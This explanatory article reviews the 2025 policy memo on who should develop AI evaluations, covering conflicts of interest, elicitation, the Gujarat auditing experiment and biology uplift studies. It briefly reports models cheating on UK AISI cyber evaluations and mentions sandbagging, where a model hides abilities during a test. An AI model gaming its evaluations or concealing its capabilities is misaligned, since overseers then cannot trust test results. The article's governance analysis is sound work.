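# "Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?", the 2025 Oxford Martin and IAPS paper on dividing the work of building AI tests

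## Who wrote the paper and what question it asks

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. AI companies test the models they build. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes (AISIs), public bodies that study and test advanced AI. A few organisations outside both groups, called third-party evaluators, do similar work. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) ask who should design these tests, and how the answer should depend on the risk and the testing method.

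The question is hard to answer because the people best able to write a test often have the most to lose from it. An AI company knows its own model and has much of the data and skill that a good test needs, but it also wants the model to pass. Third-party evaluators who depend on contracts from AI companies have a milder conflict of interest. Governments are more independent, though they can be slow to build expertise in a new field. Thurnherr and colleagues therefore ask both which actors can develop a given evaluation and which of those should. They compare four ways of organising the work, list criteria for choosing, and propose measures to help a market of independent developers grow.

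### Authors and origin

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), a research group at the University of Oxford, published the memo *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* on 14 January 2025. Robert Trager, who co-directs AIGI, and Lara Thurnherr, then a master's student in cyber strategy and policy, led the work and contributed equally. The memo grew out of a workshop to which Merlin Stein, an Oxford doctoral student, was a core contributor. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, links to the memo in a two-sentence post on its website, where it credits the publication to AIGI and lists three of its own staff, Renan Araujo, Oliver Guest and Joe O'Brien, among the coauthors.

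The memo has fifteen authors, who state that authorship does not imply agreement with every point. So a recommendation in the memo is weak evidence of what any one of them thinks, and weaker evidence of what their employers think.

Some of the authors worked for organisations that could gain from the memo's advice. Clíodhna Ní Ghuidhir was a policy adviser at Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator. Seth Donoughe led the AI team at SecureBio, which develops ways to measure the risk of biological misuse, and Oliver Sourbut worked on risk modelling and evaluations at the UK's AISI. The authors recommend that governments develop some evaluations in-house and fund third parties to develop others, which could benefit all three organisations. The biographies at the end of the memo disclose these posts. The memo would probably be worse without these authors, because people who have built tests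 know things about building them that outsiders don't. But since the group includes third-party evaluators, its recommendation to fund such evaluators should be judged on the reasons given, and the number of authors adds little support.

### What goes into developing an evaluation

Whoever develops an AI evaluation starts with a risk model, an account of how harm would come about. For a chatbot that people consult about wild mushrooms, the risk might be that a forager photographs a poisonous mushroom, the chatbot calls it edible, and the forager eats it. They then turn the risk model into a question that a test can answer, such as how often the chatbot calls a poisonous species edible when it is given a phone photograph. Asking whether the chatbot is safe for foragers would be too vague. Finally, they put together the tasks, which could be 200 photographs of mushrooms that a mycologist has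 identified.

The developer also has to decide how to put the tasks to the model. The chatbot may do badly on a blunt question and much better if the prompt tells it to examine the gills and stem first, or if it has a field guide to search. Techniques like these, which bring out what a model can do, are called elicitation. They include prompting, added tools and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). Elicitation takes work because, as Thurnherr and colleagues explain, many abilities of advanced models emerge without being designed, and nobody may know in advance whether a given model has one. Finally, the developer needs a scoring rule. Calling a death cap edible should presumably lower the chatbot's score more than declining to name a harmless species.

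That evaluation measures a capability. A safeguard evaluation could use the same photographs. If the company has trained the chatbot never to confirm that a mushroom is safe to eat, the evaluation would test whether a persistent user can get it to do so anyway.

How hard to push a model is a design choice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group of governments and the European Union, recommends that elicitation bring out abilities to the level that matters for the test's purpose, which need not be the model's upper limit. Most foragers will type one careless question, so a test of everyday risk should do something similar. A test of the most an expert could get out of the chatbot would push it much harder and cost more to develop.

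### Where developing ends and testing begins

Developing an evaluation is, in principle, separate from conducting it and interpreting the results. Conducting the mushroom test means showing the model the 200 photographs and recording its answers. Interpreting the results means deciding what the answers imply, such as whether the company should delay the chatbot's release because the model called six poisonous mushrooms edible. A different organization could do each job. For example, a mycological society might write the test, the company might run it, and a food-safety agency might judge the results.

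Official guidance published since the memo draws similar lines. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells third-party evaluators how to choose and run existing tests, but leaves building tests and interpreting results out of scope. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from NIST, the US standards agency, divides the process into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. In both, the evaluator starts by choosing an existing test, while the memo is about who should develop those tests.

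Thurnherr and colleagues concede that the boundaries are unclear. One reason is that people who interpret a result may need to know a lot about how the test was made. Six errors are more alarming if the photographs were sharp and well lit than if half were blurred. The interpreter may also need to know how expert the developers were and how much access they had to the model.

The setup used to test a model can greatly change its score. In a September 2026 result, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for one model on the same set of puzzle games. The model scored 62.7% with the standard setup, which carries forward only the notes it selects, and 99.9% with a setup that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Anyone who saw only the lower score, without knowing the setup, would have badly misjudged the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic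 papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that omits how the model was elicited is really a claim about a testing configuration. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outsiders could interpret a company's results more accurately if they knew its methods, such as whether it had tested a fine-tuned version.

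This argument doesn't require the same body to do both jobs. A full record of how the mycological society chose its photographs would let the food-safety agency interpret the errors well. The argument supports thorough documentation, or letting the interpreter watch the test being developed, and Thurnherr and colleagues mention both.

Their other reason is harder to address with paperwork. Ideally, a developer writes a test once and it works on any current or future model. The mushroom photographs would work this way, but the prompts may not. Eliciting an ability by hand means repeatedly trying a prompt, reading the answers and rewording it, and wording that suits one chatbot can fail with the next. A developer who does this needs about as much access to the model as the people who will later run the test.

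Evaluators can have different degrees of access to a model. Charnock and colleagues define black-box access as the ability to send the model questions and see its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access is full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model. The mycological society could write its prompts with black-box access. To find out whether training on a field guide would make the chatbot an expert, it would need to fine-tune the model, which a company may hesitate to allow.

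The 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science supports the second reason. It notes that evaluators learn little about what a model could do from a badly suited prompt. When the aim is to find a model's best performance, it advises tuning prompts to that model and documenting what changed, why, and with what effect. It also advises tuning on different items from those used for the final score. As a rule of thumb, a handful of items are enough for first experiments, with 70–80% used for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result. For the mushroom test, that might mean 3, 147 and 50 photographs respectively. Without this separation, the prompt may end up fitting the particular pictures used for scoring, which would make the chatbot look better than it is.

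The network treats all this as part of running an evaluation, while Thurnherr and colleagues treat building an elicitation method as part of developing one. Who does that work therefore depends on which scheme a government adopts. The mycological society doesn't need access to the chatbot if it supplies only photographs and a scoring rule, but it does if it also supplies the prompts. Any rule about who should "develop" an evaluation first has to specify whether that includes building the elicitation method.

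### The study of auditing behind the memo

The framework adapts earlier work by some of the same people. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, asked who should audit advanced AI, using "audit" broadly enough to cover evaluations. Three of its five authors, Stein, Trager and Amin Oueslati, went on to write the memo with twelve others. (Stein and colleagues have since retitled the preprint *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations -- AISIs?*, so the study circulates under two names.)

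They compared nine auditing regimes, eight in the United States and one in the European Union. The American regimes covered the certification of civil aircraft, the authorisation of radio-frequency devices, the approval of medical software, the auditing of company accounts, the rating of financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. The European one covered the oversight of large online platforms. For each regime, they looked at who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. These steps match the memo's three steps of developing, conducting and interpreting.

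Stein and colleagues found that public bodies do more of the work where four factors are high: the potential harm to third parties (the risk externality), uncertainty about the risk, the cost of verifying that a firm complies, and the sensitivity of the information involved. They call the combination criticality. Most of these factors are hard to measure directly, so they used proxies. They judged the cost of verification by how invasive the test procedure was, and uncertainty by the length of the relevant technical standards and the share still in draft. They then rated each factor low, medium or high.

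For civil aircraft, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For devices that emit radio signals, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies check the auditors. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that 1,800 full-time US government staff work on auditing aircraft and fewer than 30 on auditing radio devices. They attribute the gap mainly to criticality: the devices can do less harm, the information is less sensitive, and testing them doesn't take extensive trials.

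The explanation is plausible, but the study's ratings support it less clearly than the text suggests. The appendix rates information sensitivity as high for both aircraft and radio devices, so the two differ only on the other three factors. On the study's scale, where low is 1 and high is 3, the four ratings average 2.5 for aircraft and 1.75 for radio devices. Stein and colleagues also raise another possible explanation, which is that radio devices are too numerous and varied for a regulator to test each one, whereas a few large firms dominate aviation. It is hard to say how much criticality and market concentration each contribute, because the study has only nine cases and both factors are high in aviation and lower in radio devices.

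Stein and colleagues acknowledge a larger limit, which is that they describe who audits what but don't measure whether the audits work or establish that criticality causes public involvement. To turn this description into advice, they assume, following a theory from institutional economics, that a regime works well when the auditor's characteristics fit the conditions of the industry. Without that assumption, the study shows how other dangerous industries divide the work, but not whether AI should copy them.

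The study is also least informative about the development step, which is a further gap for the memo's purposes. Stein and colleagues present their conclusions for AI in a grid whose rows are audits of a company's governance, its security and its models. Model audits are divided into benchmarks, adversarial tests (attempts to make a model misbehave) and studies of wider impact. The columns are the three steps of developing tests, collecting evidence and judging it. For collecting and judging evidence, the choice of auditor depends on the type of audit, with public bodies most involved in tests that need grey-box or white-box access. For development, all kinds of auditor may take part in every type of audit.

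The case studies offer little basis for a more precise answer. According to the appendix, the regulator helps develop the standards in at least eight of the nine industries, so the industries differ mostly in the other two steps. "Developing" in those cases includes setting the rules that firms and auditors must follow, which is quite different from building an AI test by choosing photographs of mushrooms and working out how to prompt a chatbot. The staffing estimates also leave out development.

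Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier study focused on conducting evaluations and interpreting their results. They keep its central trade-off, between public accountability and efficiency, and several of its factors. The earlier study's grid let everyone develop evaluations, but they propose a procedure for deciding who can and who should develop each one. This extension is their own argument, and evidence from the nine industries makes it somewhat plausible but doesn't test it.

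## The four ways to develop an evaluation and the criteria for choosing

Thurnherr and colleagues describe four ways to organise the work of developing an evaluation. An AISI can do it alone, perhaps with advice from experts elsewhere in government. It can hire outside experts and develop the evaluation jointly with them. An AISI or an AI company can give a grant to a third party, which then works independently. Or an AI company can develop the evaluation itself, either because it has promised to or because the law requires it. Thurnherr and colleagues list these advantages and drawbacks:

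| Approach | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| AISI alone | Information security; independence; access to classified information | Needs a lot of resources; does little to help other evaluation developers grow |
| AISI with contracted experts | Specialised expertise; easier oversight; access to classified information | Needs a lot of resources; coordination costs |
| Third party with a grant | Helps other developers grow; replication; freedom to experiment | Less quality control and oversight; less public accountability |
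| AI company | High expertise; cost-effective | Conflict of interest; less quality control and oversight |

For the mushroom chatbot, a food-safety agency could write the whole test, hire a mycologist to help write it, fund the mycological society to write its own, or leave the job to the company.

A government can use several of these approaches at once. The UK AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* lists developing and conducting evaluations as the institute's first core function, but the institute also pays others to develop them. According to Contracts Finder (2025), the UK government's procurement site, it hired a company in October 2024, three months before the memo came out, to administer a fund for external evaluations. The £2.3 million contract ran until March 2025, and the aim was to "massively increase the number of evaluations in our suite". So the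 choice of approach is probably best made one evaluation at a time, as Thurnherr and colleagues propose.

The grant approach groups funding from AI companies with funding from other sources, though the incentives differ. The mycological society has little reason to please the chatbot company if the food-safety agency funds it, but if the company does, the society may worry about its next grant. Thurnherr and colleagues warn elsewhere in the memo about third parties that depend on AI companies, yet they don't list conflict of interest as a drawback of grants. It would have been clearer to treat company money separately. They also mention foundations as funders, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, has invited proposals for work on capability evaluations.

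The terms of the support matter too. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), which Trager co-wrote, distinguishes control over a test's design from control over the computing power, data, funding and model access needed to run it. The paper covers twelve African evaluation projects. One was Uhura, a benchmark that African researchers designed but ran on commercial models through the companies' interfaces, with free credits from OpenAI. African teams that controlled the design but depended on others for the rest had at most partial independence. The two teams with high independence controlled both. Adan and colleagues point out that this link is partly built into their definition of independence, and that they have few cases. Still, a third party that needs a company's goodwill to run its test is in a weak position to publish unfavorable results about that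 company.

The memo has no separate category for academia. Academics appear mainly as grant recipients, though an AISI could presumably also hire them as contractors. This grouping leaves out the useful fact that a salaried professor needs repeat business less than a commercial evaluator does.

The memo's four approaches also include no direct equivalent of a private auditor appointed by a public body. A contracted expert works alongside the AISI, and a grant recipient works with much less oversight. Stein and colleagues treat appointed auditors as a separate type, with specialist skills and a reason to do good work, because the public body decides whether to reappoint them. They add that many such auditors currently have conflicts of interest, for example because they also do consulting.

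### Criteria that depend on the risk

The memo's abstract mentions nine criteria for choosing who should develop an evaluation, but the body lists eight, four about the risk and four about the testing method. Thurnherr and colleagues don't intend the criteria as a detailed algorithm, so whoever applies them has to judge how much weight to give each one.

The expertise criterion favours whoever already understands the risk, often a private organisation. Even a simple list of questions may need a virologist to write it. Thurnherr and colleagues add that public and private bodies can both build expertise over time if they have enough resources, especially when the public cares about the risk. An evaluation may also need local expertise. Adan and colleagues note that in a 2025 test of AI agents by several AISIs, automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute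 took part. Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing, but other institutes built the scoring tools. The records don't show that this division of labour caused the errors, though people who speak a language are better placed to notice scoring errors in it.

Information sensitivity favours AISIs because some tests, such as those on biological or nuclear weapons, require classified data. Some people in industry have security clearances, but large-scale classified work is difficult in the private sector and impossible with the most sensitive material. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overestimating how often this matters, since much of the work on biological risk needs no clearance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessment may be most helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where companies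 may lack data or expertise.

Urgency matters when a plausible worst case includes harm in the near future and no adequate test exists. Thurnherr and colleagues think the actor or combination of actors that can develop a test fastest should then do so. That will sometimes be the AI company, which already has the model and the staff. Choosing the company is awkward if the risk is also severe, because severity is their main reason for wanting a more independent developer.

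The remaining risk criterion is the developer's incentive to prevent the harm, and it favours public bodies when the stakes are high. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest using the likelihood and scale of harm to third parties as a proxy for the stakes. As a preliminary guide, they point to the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", which includes a death, serious harm to someone's health, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. This threshold is quite low. It covers both the death of one forager after trusting the chatbot and an engineered pandemic, so a government would need a finer scale to decide which evaluations to develop itself.

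### Criteria that depend on the method

Model access is the most complicated of the method criteria. It matters little for model-neutral tests, such as the mushroom photographs, and more for prompts that need tuning to one model. Where it matters, the AI company has the advantage, followed by anyone to whom the company or the law gives access.

Evaluation developers need deeper access when a model is openly released. Anyone can download such a model and fine-tune it for a harmful purpose, so a test of misuse has to cover fine-tuned versions. Thurnherr and colleagues extend this to some closed models, because someone could steal or leak the weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves). After an open release, everyone has the access they need. UK AISI, for example, has evaluated the hacking abilities of leading open-weight models. Lack of access is therefore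 the biggest problem just before an open release, when a good test requires deep access and only the company has it.

Testing before release is sensitive for any company, open or closed, because it wants to keep its work from competitors, so outsiders often have to wait until a model is released. None of the five African benchmarking projects in the study by Adan and colleagues documented access to a model before its release, and their evidence came too late to affect release decisions.

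Thurnherr and colleagues suggest several remedies. A company can offer a research interface that gives approved outsiders more access than ordinary customers get, or let outsiders develop their tests on its own servers. Governments can also require companies to give access to an AISI or to particular third parties. Stein and colleagues add a cheaper option: developing a test on an open model and transferring it to closed ones. That should work better for questions than for prompts. The Frontier Model Forum supports giving outside assessors suitable access, but recommends sharing only the minimum information necessary. This wording leaves open who decides what is necessary, and at present the company usually does.

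The cost criterion favours organisations that can pay for the main expenses, which are data, expert time and computing power. AISIs differ widely in these resources. According to Adan and colleagues, Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but no documented computing resources of its own. Whether an AISI can develop a particular test may therefore depend on the country. Thurnherr and colleagues allow for such differences and suggest that institutes could specialise. Those in countries with leading AI companies might develop the tests that need the most access and share them with the others.

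Technical skill includes prompting and knowledge of a model's inner workings, but not subject knowledge, such as expertise in viruses or mushrooms. This criterion favours AI companies and specialised evaluators. Developers have to anticipate that a model may get a good score without doing the task as intended, which is hard even for skilled ones. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating behaviour in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

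Verifiability is a public body's ability to tell whether a test written by someone else is good. Good documentation helps, as does a method that follows existing standards or that other researchers have replicated. When a test is easy to check, a government can more safely leave its development to a third party. A second mycologist could quickly confirm that the photographs carry the right labels, but would need more thought to notice that the test left out a deadly species that grows only in one region.

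Thurnherr and colleagues point out that the two groups of criteria interact. More dangerous risks call for more reliable methods, which can require deeper access to the model. Some risks, such as deception by the model, are hard to assess without examining its inner workings. A severe risk is therefore a reason to want an evaluation developer who is independent of the company but has access that the company normally keeps to itself. An AISI with legal powers of access would meet both needs, but one that relies on the company's cooperation may not.

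### The conflict-of-interest argument

The case for public involvement depends mainly on an argument about incentives, which goes roughly like this:

1. AI companies gain the most from advanced AI, so they should arguably bear most of the cost of evaluating it.
2. A duty to pay for a test doesn't make a company the right one to perform it. Companies gain from favourable results, especially if governments use those results to regulate them.
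3. Third parties that need steady work from AI companies also have a reason to be lenient.
4. The more important it is to prevent a harm, the more it matters that the test's developer wants to prevent it.
5. Therefore, where companies and third parties both have other incentives, public bodies should do more of the work as the stakes rise.

The point about companies is strong because a company can get a favourable result by writing easy questions or making little effort to elicit the model's abilities. Thurnherr and colleagues also mention sandbagging, in which someone prompts or trains a model to hide an ability. An independently designed test offers little protection against this if the company controls the model during the test.

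The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but can't replace it, because internal teams know their systems best. That is a good reason to keep those teams involved, but they still have a conflict of interest, and the companies behind the Forum's report have an obvious stake in the question.

The conclusion is less secure. Third parties are compromised when the companies they test also choose and pay them, but a government could change who chooses and pays them while leaving the testing to private organisations. An experiment in India tried almost exactly this with pollution testing.

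### The experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants hired and paid their own auditors. The rules required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years, barred audit firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to disqualify auditors who filed false reports. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years, as reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

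The researchers randomly put about half of the 473 plants in their sample under the new system. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Plants in the control group reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper audit would usually cost. Under the new system, staff from independent engineering colleges also made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, fees ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, and auditors earned more if their readings were closer to these checks.

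Audits under the old system were very inaccurate. In the control group, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the independent checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. Under the new system, that share fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more violations at plants that hadn't hired them. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

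Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonuses began, which is some evidence that paying for accuracy helped, but the researchers didn't randomise that change separately. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

For AI evaluations, the experiment gives good reason to believe that financial dependence can corrupt third parties, even certified ones with rules against cheating. It gives weaker support for having public bodies do the testing, because the auditors were private firms under both systems and became much more honest once the plants no longer chose and paid them. The second system is close to using a publicly appointed auditor, an option that the memo's four approaches leave out. No plants in the experiment audited themselves, so it provides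 no direct evidence about AI companies that write their own tests.

The results are also about conducting tests, while the memo is about developing them. In Gujarat, regulations specified which pollutants to measure and how to format the reports. Auditors who wanted to please a client had to misreport a number, and a second visit with the same equipment could expose them. Someone designing an AI test can please a client without misreporting anything. If the mycological society used only sharp photographs of common species, the test would be too easy even if every result were accurate.

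Duflo and colleagues' explanation of bias in Gujarat applies to test design much better than their remedies do. Bias in a test's design is harder to check for. A government could pay a second team to write its own mushroom test, and become suspicious if the chatbot did far worse on it, but two honest teams might also disagree about what a realistic photograph looks like. Paying test developers for accuracy, as in Gujarat, would be difficult without an agreed answer to compare their tests with. Random assignment would also be difficult, because the Frontier Model Forum reports that few organisations can assess advanced AI rigorously and securely, whereas Duflo and colleagues had 42 audit firms in the first year, all certified to do the same job.

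### Delays and pressures in government

Thurnherr and colleagues concede that government agencies tend to avoid risk when spending taxpayers' money, and that bureaucratic inertia can slow them down in new fields. Private firms, especially startups, are more willing to bet on work that may not pay off soon, and they often attract people with specialised skills. Stein and colleagues similarly rate public bodies' resources as inflexible.

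Gujarat's regulator took about three years to act on the findings of an experiment it had helped to run. According to 3ie (2019), which funded the study, the regulator's leaders formally approved the new audit rules in 2012 but didn't implement them until January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the 2015 guidelines require random assignment. A similar delay in AI would span several generations of models.

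Governments can be quicker when they have prepared. The government awarded the contract to administer the UK institute's evaluation fund on 21 October 2024, 12 days after the deadline, through an existing purchasing system. One contract is weak evidence, and hiring an administrator is much easier than building a good test, but the example suggests that some of the delay comes from procurement rules, which a government can change in advance.

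Governments may also have reasons to avoid unwelcome test results. A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country may prefer not to publish a test that embarrasses one of them, and officials who have praised a model may not want to learn that it is dangerous. Public bodies can also neglect the information they receive. Before the experiment in Gujarat, the regulator thought the audits were too inaccurate to use and gave them little more than a formal review. Industry went to court to end the audit requirement, arguing that the regulator wasn't following up on the reports. Public accountability is a reason to expect better incentives from a government than from a company, but how much better depends on whether anyone outside the government can see the tests and complain about them.

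## How the paper sorts actors, tested on biological and cyber evaluations

Thurnherr and colleagues turn their criteria into a two-step procedure. A government first identifies who can develop a given evaluation, based on the expertise, security clearances, money and model access it requires. It then chooses the most suitable of these developers by asking who is likely to produce an effective test fastest, and who is independent enough, given how important it is to prevent the harm. If a developer's interests differ from the public's, the government should also ask whether a public body could detect a faulty test, and how long that would take.

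The first step would rule out a food-safety agency with no mycologist, leaving the mycological society and the company as candidates to build the mushroom chatbot's test. The company might finish sooner, but it wants its chatbot to pass. A government could still choose the company if a second mycologist could find any flaws in the test within a week, but the society would be the better choice if the flaws would be discovered only after a forager had eaten a poisonous mushroom.

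One drawback of starting with capability is that it can change. The agency could hire a mycologist, for example. A government that considers only who is capable today will often choose the AI company, and its own institute may never get the practice it needs. The procedure works better if "capable" includes anyone who could become capable before the government needs the test.

### The three worked cases

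In an appendix, Thurnherr and colleagues apply the framework to three evaluations. One of them uses a human-uplift study, an experiment that measures how much a model helps people with a task, compared with people who lack it. Their ratings and recommendations are as follows:

| Evaluation | What the work requires | Features of the risk | Recommended developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, tested with deep model access | Very specific skills; classified information; extensive access | Large harm to third parties; medium uncertainty; low standardisation | AISIs and related public bodies |
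| Help with bioweapons from unclassified information, tested with human-uplift studies | Very specific skills; little sensitive information; no special access | Large harm to third parties; high uncertainty; medium standardisation | Several third parties with public funding; possibly also AI companies under a mandate |
| Cyber misuse, tested with black-box adversarial tests | Fairly specific skills; some sensitive information; no special access | Large harm to third parties; high uncertainty; low standardisation | Several third parties with public funding; possibly also AI companies under a mandate |

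The mandates would cover only tests that a public body can verify.

The strongest reason to have AISIs develop the bioweapons-instructions test is that government specialists can work with classified material without creating a new security risk. One drawback is that an AISI may depend on the company's cooperation for access.

The need for classified information and deep access explains why only one of the three cases goes to AISIs. Severity doesn't explain it, since the potential harm is large in all three. This is in tension with the memo's argument that public bodies should do more of the work as the stakes rise, though public funding of third parties partly resolves it. The suggested mandates are harder to reconcile with that argument, and they depend heavily on public bodies being able to spot a bad test.

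### Problems with the sorting

In the appendix, Thurnherr and colleagues judge suitability by harm to third parties, the uncertainty of the risk and the level of standardisation. Uncertainty and standardisation aren't among their numbered criteria, although they mention that a test is easier to verify if it follows existing standards. The appendix's ratings leave out speed and independence, which are central to the procedure in the main text.

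The extra factors resemble ones in the earlier study by Stein and colleagues, who used the state of an industry's technical standards as a proxy for uncertainty. In the memo, less standardisation doesn't always go with more uncertainty, since the bioweapons-instructions test has less of both than the uplift study. Stein and colleagues also associated high uncertainty with more public involvement, whereas the memo assigns the two high-uncertainty cases to third parties. A possible reason is that when nobody is sure how a harm would come about, several teams with different ideas will probably notice more than a single team would, but Thurnherr and colleagues don't explain the change.

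Another difficulty is that cyber tests have low standardisation, which by the paper's own reasoning makes them harder to verify. Yet "Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?" suggests that companies might have to develop verifiable cyber tests. Such tests may exist, but a government would have to identify them before it could write the mandate.

The memo also doesn't weight its criteria. Suppose an AI company could build a cyber test in two months and a university team would need eight. The company would be faster but the university would be more independent, and the memo doesn't explain how much delay to accept for that independence. The question about faulty tests helps a little. If an AISI could check the company's test in two weeks, the government could choose the company, but if checking would take a year, it would still have to choose between speed and independence.

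Thurnherr and colleagues also give two answers about who should develop the uplift study. In the main text, they argue that it requires little apart from subject expertise, so decision-makers can choose a developer based on how urgent the evaluation is and how much they prioritise preventing the harm. In the appendix, they recommend funding third parties and perhaps mandating company tests. These answers are compatible if, in the appendix, they assume a government that takes the risk very seriously but can wait for several grant recipients. They don't state that assumption, and a government in a hurry could reasonably choose differently.

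Their general reply is that they want the framework only to make these decisions more systematic, not to settle them. This answers the complaint about weights well, because any fixed weights would be arbitrary and governments can reasonably disagree about them. But it doesn't explain why the factors change between the main text and the appendix, and even a framework that only guides decisions should use the same factors throughout.

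"Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?" lists other limitations. Researchers don't yet know enough about the scale of particular AI risks to rank them well. The right choice of developer will change as AI abilities spread, new risks emerge and new testing methods arrive with unknown costs, so the paper recommends that public bodies keep monitoring the criteria. Countries also differ in their secrecy rules and supply of outside evaluators, so the same test might suit an AISI in one country and a university in another.

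### Who has run the uplift studies

Several organisations have run human-uplift studies in biology since the memo came out, so this is the easiest of the three cases to compare with practice. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the largest one in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of biology tasks (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Half, chosen at random, could use AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

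Active Site is the kind of developer that the memo recommends, but others funded its study. In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the nonprofit thanks the Frontier Model Forum, the funder Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation for their support. Part of the money came through the Forum from the industry whose models were being tested. Pooled money makes an evaluator less dependent on any single company, but all the companies stood to gain from a reassuring result.

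Hong and colleagues report that the funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it. But the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. Giving an industry representative a seat on that board weakens the study's independence, even if the board never misused its position.

The trial's other precautions were strong. The researchers registered the main outcome in advance, an independent statistician assigned participants to groups, and the people who scored the work didn't know who had used AI. The researchers also disclosed changes to the plan, such as lowering the threshold for success on one task after the trial but before they knew which participants were in which group. These precautions make it hard for a funder to influence the numbers, but a funder could still influence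 which question the researchers ask, such as whether they study novices or experts.

The trial also shows how hard it can be to detect a weak test in advance. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. A public body that reviewed the plan would probably have approved it, since outside experts also overestimated how many people would succeed. It took the full eight weeks to find out that the tasks were too hard for a trial of that size.

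Thurnherr and colleagues assumed that an uplift study would be relatively cheap because it involves no lengthy technical or iterative process. But the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people over a year of dedicated work, according to the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped lead it. That work included piloting the tasks, getting ethics approval and recruiting participants. By METR's figures, one leading set of biology test questions cost about $0.4 million to develop and another cost $2.9 million. So a large uplift trial is not cheap, though it may cost no more than a good set of questions. METR considers the shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can run the operation, a bigger barrier than money. A government that wants to fund several third parties may therefore not find enough capable teams.

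Uplift studies are also slow. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and the full results appeared about six months after it ended. According to METR, companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and planning its release. METR therefore proposes running in-depth trials perhaps twice a year, to check whether the quicker tests that companies run on each model are still informative. It adds that this works only if a company can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which isn't possible once anyone can download the model. An uplift study may therefore be the wrong method for an urgent test, whoever develops it.

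The trial may also have needed more cooperation from AI companies than the memo's ratings suggest. Participants used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers, and ordinary customers can't always turn these off. An uplift study may therefore need a version of a model that the public can't get, even though it doesn't need access to the model's inner workings.

### Different designs, different answers

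A computer-based study gave a very different impression. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices answered difficult biology questions and did related computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The study came from SecureBio and Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio co-wrote both this study and the memo.

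The two studies used AI models from the same period, so most of the difference probably comes from the participants' tasks. Answering a question about laboratory work is easier than doing the work. A minister who had funded only one of the studies might have been alarmed or reassured, depending on which one. This is good evidence for the memo's advice to fund several third parties, provided that they use different designs, because three teams with the same question set would have added much less.

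Outsiders can also learn more from a trial when they can see its records. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) describe how SecureBio and RAND, a research institute, reviewed the transcripts of the Active Site participants' conversations with AI. The models had often given wrong advice, so the participants' lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only obstacle. SecureBio and RAND also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. The original result may therefore already be out of date, and a government could not have learned this from the completion rates alone.

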